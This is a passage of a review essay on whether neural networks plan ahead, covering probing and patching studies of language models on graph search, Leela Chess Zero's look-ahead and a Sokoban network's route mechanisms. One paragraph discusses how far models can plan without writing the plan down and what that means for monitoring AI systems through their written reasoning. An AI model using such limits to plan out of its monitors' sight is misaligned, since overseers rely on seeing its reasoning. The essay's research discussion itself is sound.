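| As in the second row, but with paragraphs that mention only first moves restored | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |
| As in the fourth row, but with paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies also restored | 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4% |

The written reasoning affected the choice, since removing the analysis of the chosen move often changed which move the model chose. Restoring only the shallow paragraphs brought back nearly all the original moves, and restoring the replies added almost nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write deep lookahead but fail to act on it.

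The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the models no longer needed the deeper analysis once the rest of the reasoning was present. A restored paragraph might contain the claim that a move looks strong, and the model might have written that claim because of the earlier, deeper analysis. To rule this out, the researchers would have to delete the deeper analysis as soon as the model wrote it and have the model rewrite all the later reasoning.

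## How far ahead, and over how many alternatives, do language models look?

The language models tested so far can look ahead three to eight steps when a task forces them to do it without writing anything down. That range comes from a single artificial path-finding task, so it is a rough guide at best. Researchers know much less about how many alternatives a model represents at once. Small networks trained to find paths seem to keep some information about a correct path they don't take, but nobody has shown that they use it.

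How far ahead a model looks and how many alternatives it considers need separate measurements, because one can be large while the other is small. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate rhymes active several words before it needed a rhyme. A model that traces a route backward from its destination might look much further ahead but represent only one route.

The variety of a model's outputs doesn't measure how far ahead it looks or how many alternatives it considers, since a network that holds two equally good routes will still write the same one every time under greedy decoding. Holding two routes is also different from committing to one. Researchers have to find each alternative in the activations to count them. Ideally, they would also suppress one and see whether another takes its place, as "habit" did in Haiku.

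### Compressing activations into codes

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks and tried to measure how far ahead they look and over how many alternatives. They measured the mutual information between two parts of a network's computation instead of using probes, because probes can learn things the network doesn't use. Mutual information is hard to estimate from raw activations, since a typical prompt in one of their tasks produces 591,360 numbers.

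They therefore trained a vector-quantised variational autoencoder to compress the activations. Its encoder turns them into a short list of numbers and replaces that list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Its decoder then approximates the activations from that entry alone. The entry's position in the codebook is its code. They used 256 codes for all of the language model's activations over the prompt, and 64 for its last-layer activations at a single later token.

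They ran the network on many prompts and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. If $Z_P$ is the code for the prompt and $Z_\tau$ is the code for the activations that determine a token $\tau$ places after the first new one, then

$$I(Z_P; Z_\tau) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The researchers divided each result by the largest value in the same experiment, so their curves show how the information is spread over later tokens, but not how much there is.

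To check the method, they built pairs of variables with known mutual information, and the codes ranked the pairs correctly. But the compression discards a lot of information. For the 591,360 numbers above, the error in the rebuilt activations was 75% as large as the activations themselves. A low score could therefore mean that the code lost information the network had.

### Grammar and path-finding

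In the first task, the networks continued sentences from an artificial grammar. The prompt's information about later activations fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, and a network more than twice as large showed the same rapid decline. This suggests a short planning horizon, which suits a task where nearby tokens determine most of what comes next.

In the second task, the prompt listed a random graph's connections in shuffled order, and the network had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Short paths had two intermediate nodes and long paths had four. On short paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, so this time the information did not fall steadily with distance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person working backward from the goal.

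The comparison is reasonable, but the second intermediate node is also the one next to the goal, so a network could find it by looking up a single connection. The researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the path changed. They acknowledge that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning, and use it only to compare settings.

To study alternatives, the researchers gave each graph two correct paths that shared only their endpoints, along with decoy paths of the same length that never reached the goal. For the graphs a network had solved, they measured how much information the prompt carried about the correct path the network hadn't written, then divided that by the information the prompt carried about a decoy. They compared ordinary training with training to predict two tokens at once.

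| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Two tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Every ratio is above 1, so the networks kept more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness.

Two simpler explanations remain. First, either correct path counted as a right answer in training. If the training answers used both about equally often, the best prediction for the first step gives each path half the probability, so the network needs both first nodes just to predict the next token. Second, each correct path contains a neighbour of the goal, node 2, and the decoys do not. A network that only marked the goal's neighbours would score above 1 without following either path. The marked node would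 be one of two on a short path but one of four on a long path, which could help explain why the ratio fell. The researchers also calculated the information differently for long paths, so the two sets of ratios aren't directly comparable.

The network trained only on next tokens may not have looked far enough ahead to choose an arm on long paths, despite its 60% accuracy. Those graphs had two correct arms and one decoy, so a network that picked an arm at random and followed it to the end would be right two-thirds of the time. It did, however, have to avoid some dead-end side branches. Short graphs had two decoys, so 92% is much better than guessing.

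### How training can remove the need to plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, explain why a network might fail to learn such a task. They use a star graph, in which several arms of equal length extend from a central start node. The network receives the graph's connections in shuffled order, along with the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal.

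Suppose one arm runs 7, 3, 9, 1 and another runs 7, 5, 2, 6. The start is 7 and the goal is 6. Nothing near the start shows whether to go to 3 or to 5. The easy method is to begin at 6 and trace the connections back through 2 and 5 to 7. The network can then write this path in reverse.

But ordinary training supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, a practice called teacher forcing. If *p* is the prompt and $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ is the correct path, training maximises

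$$\sum_i \log P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

When the network has to predict the 2, it has already received the 5, so it only needs to find the connection that starts at 5 and copy the other end. It can predict every later node in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

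Once the network has learned the cheat, predicting those later nodes no longer helps it learn to trace the path back from the goal. It can learn this only from the choice between 3 and 5, which it gets right reliably only if every step of the backward search is right. If each of *l* steps could use any of *C* operations, there are $C^l$ combinations, or 100,000 for ten operations and five steps, and a nearly correct combination gets no credit.

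They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer (the usual design for language models), a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design. The networks fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with *d* arms, their answers were correct about 1/*d* of the time, the same as guessing. When given a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, wherever it led.

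The star-graph networks never learned which way to go, which is different from the common complaint that small errors accumulate. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of tokens has an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens, but it may still have a good plan that it fails to carry out.

Two changes to the training helped. When the networks had to write the path from goal to start, even those trained from scratch solved the task. When they had to predict every node from the prompt alone, with the earlier answers hidden, some solved the easier graphs, and learned the nodes nearest the goal first. The networks could evidently represent the solution, but ordinary training didn't lead them to it.

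*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that the cheat is only part of the explanation. Models could learn the task with ordinary next-token training after small changes, such as randomly hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens, or listing each arm's connections in order. These changes helped less as the graphs grew. Frydenlund argues that the task is hard because it is so minimal that it contains no easier subtasks from which a network could learn one step of the search at a time.

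Bachmann and Nagarajan also conjectured that the same failure would affect storytelling, where a writer may need to decide on a backstory before introducing the conflict it will resolve. They expected models trained on next tokens to write arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings. Frydenlund calls the conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited, and seems to be right, because ordinary text contains many easy cases of looking ahead as well as hard ones. For example, the larger Qwen-3 models learned to choose "an" to fit a noun they had not yet written.

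Other researchers have changed the training objective. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that small transformers trained to predict two tokens at once learn to search backward from the goal. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that networks trained to predict their own next activations solved every star graph tested, while networks trained to predict several tokens did not. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, trained networks to run several steps ahead in their activations before choosing a token, and saw large gains on mazes and Sudoku. These results show what networks can learn when the training objective is changed, but not what ordinary language models do.

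### Depth without written steps

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used star graphs to measure how far ahead models can look in a single forward pass, meaning one run through the network's layers. The model only had to name the first node on the correct arm, so it couldn't use the Clever Hans cheat, but its only training signal was the weak one that the cheat leaves behind.

The depth is the number of nodes on each arm beyond the start. The researchers began at three, because at two the answer is simply the goal's neighbour. They used graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 arms and corrected the accuracy for guessing:

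$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where *k* is the number of arms. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. A model passed at a given depth if its skill was clearly above zero for at least one number of arms. The researchers trained a fresh copy of each model for each depth, so that it couldn't build up from easier graphs.

| Model | Training graphs | Greatest depth passed |
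|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | none (solved examples in the prompt) | 7 |

The small transformer's success at depth three is broadly consistent with the earlier failures. Frydenlund's smallest graphs had a depth of four, and this transformer also fails at that depth. The networks tested by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues succeeded on short paths, which had a depth of three, but had poor accuracy on long paths, which had a depth of five, after ordinary training.

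Models could search graphs deeper than any they could learn from directly. Those trained on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but those trained at depth five learned a method that worked better than chance up to depth eight. On deeper graphs, many of the wrong answers were nodes further along the correct arm, which accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors. We would expect these errors from a model that traces the path back from the goal but stops too soon.

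The models no longer hit this limit when they wrote the steps down. After only 20 training updates on written backward searches, they solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest that Xu and colleagues tried.

They conclude that scale improves breadth much more than depth. The small transformer failed with ten arms even at depth three, while the larger models handled ten arms easily. But although the experiment tells us a good deal about how far ahead models look, it gives little evidence of how many alternatives they consider, because a backward search follows one path however many arms there are. The small transformer's attention suggests that it searched this way. When it succeeded on graphs with three or more arms, it concentrated its attention to the connections on the correct arm.

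The exact ceilings are less certain than they look in the table. At depth five, Qwen 3 32B was nearly perfect with four or five arms but no better than guessing with two, three or ten. GPT-4o failed at that depth only with four arms. No obvious property of the task explains this pattern, so luck in the training runs may have mattered, and further runs might have reached greater depths. The larger models were also trained on far fewer graphs, so it is hard to isolate the effect of scale. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the ceiling, but think this unlikely because the failures are so abrupt.

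They take the results as support for monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning, since a model that can't plan deeply in its activations has to write its plan down. The results give some support for this, but how many steps a model can plan without writing them down depends heavily on how it learned. Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a mix of easy and hard graphs, and the models handled at least 15 steps in one pass. Ordinary training data also mixes easy and hard problems. The result for GPT-5.4 is therefore the most relevant to monitoring, because it reflects what that model learned from its full training, though better prompts might have brought out deeper planning.

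### Does a model represent the path it rejects?

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for representations of alternative moves in an existing language model, Gemma-4-31B. Each prompt described a small graph with two possible first moves, A and B, that led to different rewards, and the model answered with one letter. Sion recorded the activations just before the answer and trained probes on them to identify states on the branch the model was about to reject.

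Sion fixed the method and the criterion for success in advance, then ran the first test once on sealed data. The probe had to pick the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates, and had to be right for both graphs in a related pair. Independent guesses would be right on 1/36 of pairs, or 2.8%. The probe clearly failed. It was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs, whereas a classifier that used only seven features of the text and the model's answer was right on 19.5%.

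Exploratory tests then showed that the probe was at fault. It couldn't reliably identify states on the chosen branch even when the prompt named them, because it represented each candidate by a fixed embedding that ignored the label's place in the graph. Sion replaced these embeddings with the model's activations where it read each label, and the new probe was right in both graphs for about 69% of pairs. But only two states were two steps from the start, one on each branch. A decoder that identified the one on the chosen branch and then named the other did better, at 82%. So the probe's success could have come entirely from information about the chosen branch.

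Sion then built matched pairs of worlds to block this shortcut. The rejected branch now split into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Swapping two labels in the rules switched which continuation led to the reward, but left the best move, the chosen branch and the list of candidates unchanged. In the main condition, the model read both candidate labels before it reached the first changed rule, so its activations at those labels were identical in the two worlds. A decoder that relied only on these activations and the model's choice would therefore give the same answer in both worlds and be right in exactly one.

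### Correcting the chance level

Sion had planned to count a pair as a success when the probe was right in both worlds, with a chance rate of 0.25. The 0.25 comes from treating the two guesses as independent. The table shows three ways to guess without any information about which continuation leads to the reward.

| How the decoder guesses | Both worlds right | Average accuracy per world |
|---|---|---|
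| Independently in each world | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Same answer in both worlds | 0 | 0.50 |
| Opposite answers in the two worlds | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the decoder detects that something has changed but can't distinguish which world is which, so it gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time. In Sion's simulations, this kind of guesser passed the original rule every time. Sion therefore switched to accuracy per world, where chance is 0.50 for all three, and used a statistical test that allows for the dependence between related worlds. Sion made this correction before recording the model's activations for the experiment, so it can't have been a response to a disappointing result.

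The first round was inconclusive because the new probe failed a sensitivity check, so Sion collected more data and chose a different layer. The probe then identified a state on the chosen branch from 12 candidates with 0.886 accuracy, above the required 0.80. It identified the chosen branch's continuation with 0.756 accuracy, but its 0.521 accuracy on the rejected branch's continuation was not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.18).

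### Why 0.521 does not show absence

The successful checks make this result more informative than the first failure, but they show only that the probe could read certain facts about the chosen branch. The model might store facts about the rejected branch in another form, or at a token or layer the probe didn't read. The effect might also be small. The 95% interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, and Sion estimated that even a new test with 600 families of graphs would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02.

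The order of the text also mattered, with accuracy rising to 0.703 when the changed rules came before the candidate labels. The model's activations at the labels can then reflect the change, so the probe may be detecting something computed there rather than at the moment of choice. Still, it would be wrong to say the model never represents anything about the rejected branch.

To choose between A and B, the model has to represent which move leads to the better reward, but just before answering it doesn't need to represent which state lies on the way to the worse one. In one of Sion's exploratory tests, a simple probe could decode the difference between the rewards quite accurately, so the model might have compared the two branches and kept only the result.

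These results don't contradict those of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. The unused paths in that study were correct answers that the networks could just as well have written, whereas Sion's rejected branches were worse options. An alternative is more useful to keep if the network may still need it.

### Plans that change along the way

A model's horizon can also look short because its plan changes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, describe how this might happen. Let *s* be a possible complete response and *I* the text so far. They suppose that the model weighs responses by Bayes' rule:

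$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The last factor is the model's prior preference for a response, and the one before it measures how well the text so far fits that response. They argue that a prompt written by a person differs from what the model would write, so the model is uncertain at first and the prior has more influence. As the model's own text accumulates, the model becomes more certain and may come to favour a different response. An early representation could therefore predict the later words badly even if it was a real plan.

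The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the first experiment, the models wrote 60 random guesses of people's heights, starting from 69 different values. The researchers then used regression to predict the third number ahead from the activations at each comma. The share of the variation that the regression predicted rose as the list grew, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen.

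Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan that settles down, but repetition could explain it more simply. Under greedy decoding, a model that writes a long list of numbers may fall into a repeating pattern, which is easy to predict even if the model has no plan. The researchers asked for independent guesses to reduce this problem, but the models may not have complied. The researchers also appear to have scored each regression on the same 69 sequences they used to fit it. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so a regression could fit so few sequences well without predicting new ones.

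In the second experiment, the models were asked to continue a list of 64 numbers drawn at random around a fixed average. Their first numbers were often too low, and later ones moved towards the true average. The researchers then replaced the original list with 64 numbers that each model had generated itself. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the original list and 9.4 after its own.

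That is a large change in the predicted direction, but the pattern was inconsistent. Llama started significantly closer to the truth for three of the seven averages tested and significantly further away for two. Qwen showed no significant difference for any of them. The experiment also measured only outputs, so a model that learned the average gradually and chose each number as it came could produce the same drift. The false-first-steps account is plausible, and a good reason not to treat a failed long-range prediction as proof of a short planning horizon. To support it directly, researchers would need to find an early plan, show that it influences the text, and then observe a different plan replacing it.

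## Do networks trained to play games look ahead?

Some game-playing networks do look ahead. The network inside a leading chess engine uses information about its own next move when it chooses the current one. A network that plays Sokoban builds routes for its boxes, drops routes that run into walls and chooses between those that remain. This comes close to planning in the strict sense, in which an agent predicts where its options lead and chooses by comparing the outcomes.

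### Why games make a cleaner test

A couplet can have many good second lines, so it is hard to know which later word a model should be preparing for. In a game, the rules fix what every move leads to. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that researchers can list every legal move in a chess position and use a strong chess program to check a network's choice. In positions where only one sequence of moves wins, researchers know which later move a network should represent if it looks ahead. They can also change the board so that the later move no longer works, and see how that affects the network's choice of first move.

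A network can play well without looking ahead. In chess, for example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is usually well placed, and a network can learn to recognise this pattern without computing the moves that follow. With enough such patterns, it could find strong moves in most familiar positions.

Familiarity seems to matter. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network that plays chess at a rating of 2750, around the level of a strong grandmaster, without a search program to try out moves. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the network drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The pieces move the same way, so a network that worked everything out from the rules should lose much less strength. The drop doesn't rule out look-ahead, though, because a player who looks ahead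 still has to judge the positions at the end of each line, and those would be unfamiliar too.

### A chess move that depends on the next one

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a search program that explores many lines of play. They removed the search program and kept the network, which has 15 layers and chooses a move in a single pass. The network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, with its own activations, so researchers can examine one square at a time.

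Each side's turn counts as a separate move in this study. In one of its puzzles, White first moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it on the second move, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4 on the third. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the third move.

To find positions that simple patterns would not solve, the researchers ran a much smaller network on 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each of them at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious and the third move predictable. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

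The researchers then made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by removing a pawn. They chose alterations that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the small network. They copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered position into the run on the original, and measured the change in the log odds of the winning move,

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

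where *p* is the probability Leela gives it. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. They left out the altered square and the first move's landing square, which were bound to matter, and took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. It averaged only 0.55.

Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, carries much of this information back to the first move's landing square. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that determine how much each square draws on every other. Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the weight linking the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

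Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could help compute what it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. This is the study's best evidence that Leela computes the consequences of a later move, because the piece is not yet on that square.

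They also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. If $t_1$ is the square where the first move lands and $h_y$ the activations at square *y*, the probe gives each square the score

$$s(y) = h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}$$

where *U* and *V* are learned, and picks the square with the highest score. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, against 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela. The untrained copy is a weak baseline, since a network that only recognised patterns might also mark h4 as a weak point. The interventions are better evidence.

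Leela's network keeps no memory between moves. It starts again from the new board when choosing the third move, so its earlier representation of that move can't cause it to play the move and only helps it choose the first one. In the terms used for language models, Leela plans backward but not forward, the opposite of what researchers found in many rhyming models.

The selection of puzzles limits how far the result generalizes. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than zeroing all the rest. The study therefore shows look-ahead in hard tactical positions, especially those with sacrifices, but provides little evidence about how Leela chooses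 most of its moves.

### Longer lines and second options

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the patching and probing to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the network's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, strongly in some and barely in others. A probe identified the seventh move's square more often on Leela than on an untrained network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz estimates that Leela's look-ahead reaches its limit at about the seventh move.

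L12H12 also responded to the same arrangement of squares wherever it occurred in a line. It carried information back when the opponent captured the piece the network had just moved and the network's next move landed on a different square, whether this happened at the first, third or fifth move. A mechanism that works at any point in a line is more general than a memorised answer to a particular position. It could still be a learned pattern, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

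Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle. To look for alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, A and B, each with its own third move. Patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A, and vice versa.

Some of this follows from arithmetic, because the probabilities of all the moves add up to one. Anything that weakens B therefore strengthens A, even if the network never compares the two. But B could weaken only if its score depended on its own follow-up, so Leela had computed something about both lines. Scoring each move partly by what follows it and then taking the highest score is a simple way of comparing options. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which breaks down Leela's attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons into sparse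 features, also reports parallel reasoning.

### Winning moves that Leela finds and does not play

A network that looks ahead may not act on what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela would choose if the layers after a given layer added nothing to its activations. A version that stopped after layer 10 played at a rating of about 1080, compared with 2268 for the full network. But in many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move and the final output did not. Using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that Leela solved.

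The forgotten puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. The third move's square mattered causally, the single weight in L12H12 had a similar effect, and a probe found the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Leela's separate estimate of who will win was better for the correct move than for the one it played in 97% of cases. The correct line usually involved a sacrifice, but Leela usually played a quiet move.

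Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. When they steered layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But in a general set of puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than remove an override. Most puzzle solutions are aggressive, so a push towards aggression would help even without an override. Steering in random directions helped far less, which makes a preference for safety a plausible cause, but perhaps not the only one. Whatever the cause, a network's failure to play a winning move is weak evidence that it didn't look ahead.

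### What Sokoban networks do with extra time

In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, a player who only picks moves that look good at the time often gets stuck. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on levels with four boxes in a 10 × 10 grid. The training was model-free, meaning the networks learned from rewards by trial and error, with no built-in simulator of the game and no search program. The best design has three layers that run three times before each move, and its activations carry over from one move to the next.

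They judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time. Their network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. When they trained it on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had trained on, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. The larger network also lost only 3.5% of its performance when they raised the number of boxes to seven. It can't have achieved these results by memorising whole levels, but it could have done so by memorising fragments, because short stretches of wall and floor recur from level to level.

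The effect of extra time is harder to explain by memory. The researchers kept the network from moving for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it continued to process the board. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Extra steps would not change the output of a store of memorised moves, but they should let a network that builds a route piece by piece extend that route. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the extra steps. The gain is still only indirect evidence of planning, since information might just need time to spread across the grid.

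A later paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that the network sometimes gains extra time to compute by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps. The route that probes could read from the network was worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual during the circle. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

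They also replaced circles with waiting steps of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more, so the circles helped mostly by giving it time. In levels that the network solved only after a wait, waiting kept it from pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

### How the network stores and builds a route

Bush and colleagues read the routes with probes of only 160 weights each. At each square, a probe received the 32 activations of one layer and predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off that square, or that it never would. A second set of probes predicted how the player would next step onto the square. The probes did far better than ones given the board itself. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. On hard levels, a similar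 probe in the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found that no probe was necessary. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them directly represent movement. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers repeatedly erased what these 59 channels remembered from earlier steps, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the movement channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

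The paper also traces how the network's weights build a route. In a simplified example, a box stands on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is square 7.

1. The first layers mark "push right" on square 1, because of the box, and on square 6, because of the target.
2. One set of weights extends the mark at the box forward, to square 2. Another extends the mark at the target backward, to square 5.
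3. The same weights add squares 3 and 4. The two halves meet and form a complete route.

Separate, weaker weights extend a route around corners, so routes go straight until something blocks them. Walls put negative values into the movement channels. The weights that extend a route also carry these values back along it, weakening a blocked route until another can replace it. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.

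The network can also store a move for later. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second crossing and passes it to a short-term channel after the first box has gone through. The researchers found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes found by the probes control behaviour. In 200 levels, the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 it could push a box by a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short one. They steered it with the probe's directions at chosen squares, marking the short route as "never" and marking only the first step of the long one. When they intervened in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time for walking and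 80.6% for pushing. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The network had to find the rest of the long route by itself, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes showed a new route along it. This is better evidence of planning than a change to the next move alone.

Those levels were simple and handmade. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) needed a more precise intervention and changed a box's direction as intended 49% of the time. In many of the failures, the intended push would have ruined the level. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any sensible one worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. Once they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. Nobody has yet shown a language model replacing one causally active plan with another in this way.

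### Does it compare routes?

A network could follow a stored route, and even repair it, without judging which of several routes is best. The researchers disagree about whether this network makes that judgement. Bush and colleagues describe the process as a search from both ends at once. As qualitative evidence, they show levels in which the network first plans an obvious route, then replaces it with a longer one that works, or reassigns boxes to different targets. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best.

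The 2025 paper supplies much of the missing evidence. In one level, the researchers gave a box two equally good routes to its target: down then right, or right then down. Both routes were active in the network at first, and within two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions compete, both stayed active. The network therefore holds alternatives and selects one. A small built-in bias towards "down" broke the tie. Because the routes were equally good, this level can't show that the network selects the better one.

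The network usually takes the shorter route, but apparently without measuring length. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, yet the movement channels don't reflect this penalty. The shorter route wins because its two halves meet sooner, which gives it time to suppress the other route. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

This is still a limited kind of evaluation. The network tests whether a route is passable and whether it joins a box to a target, and it drops routes that fail. Both tests predict what the pushes would do. That satisfies the strict definition that Bush and colleagues use, though more crudely than a program that estimates each plan's total reward.

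### Unfamiliar levels

Sokoban gives better evidence than chess that the mechanism works in situations absent from the network's training. Bush and colleagues show that the network forms plans in levels with extra boxes, levels where walls appear and disappear during play, and even levels without a player.

Larger boards were a harder test, because the last part of the network accepts only a 10 × 10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced that part with probes and left the rest unchanged. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. Once the board reached 16 × 16, it failed on simple zigzag corridors, even when given more time. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues made the route-extending weights 1.4 times stronger, which keeps long routes stable, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level. They chose which weights to change based on the mechanism they describe,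 so the success is hard to explain without that mechanism. It also suggests that the network's rule for extending routes was sound, but that it couldn't sustain long ones.

### Foraging

In chess and Sokoban, the network sees the whole board. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning in ForageWorld, a game where the agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it in a 96 × 96 arena. The agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Food runs out for a while where the agent has eaten, so it must leave and come back. These agents also learned by model-free training.

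In a new arena, the agents first explored in widening loops, then returned fairly directly to places where they had found food. The researchers used a regression to predict which patch an agent would return to, based on its history up to 50 steps before it ate there. Agents preferred patches where they had eaten less and avoided those where they had met more predators. Agents without memory did much worse.

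This is good evidence that the agents remember several places and choose between them sensibly, but weaker evidence that they plan. An agent could head for the patch it remembers as most attractive without representing the journey or what will happen when it arrives. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also test whether an agent's future position can be read from its activations. But an agent that keeps walking in one direction has a predictable position even if it isn't planning, and the researchers gave some agents extra training to report where they were. They fairly call the behaviour "planning-like". To show more than that, they would need to alter the agent's representation of a destination and see it change its path.

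### What does not carry over to language models

The game results show that ordinary training can produce look-ahead in a network with no search program attached. They don't make it likely that a particular language model looks ahead, because games differ from text in ways that make look-ahead easier to learn and easier for researchers to detect.

Game-playing networks are trained differently from language models. Developers train Leela's network to match the results of a search program, including how much of the search went to each alternative move, so its training data reflects the results of looking ahead. People also plan what they write, but their text shows only the words they settled on. The Sokoban network learned from the results of its own moves, and a careless push meant it didn't get the reward for finishing. Under teacher forcing, a language model never has to continue from a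 bad opening of its own, though reinforcement learning on its own output is closer to the Sokoban case.

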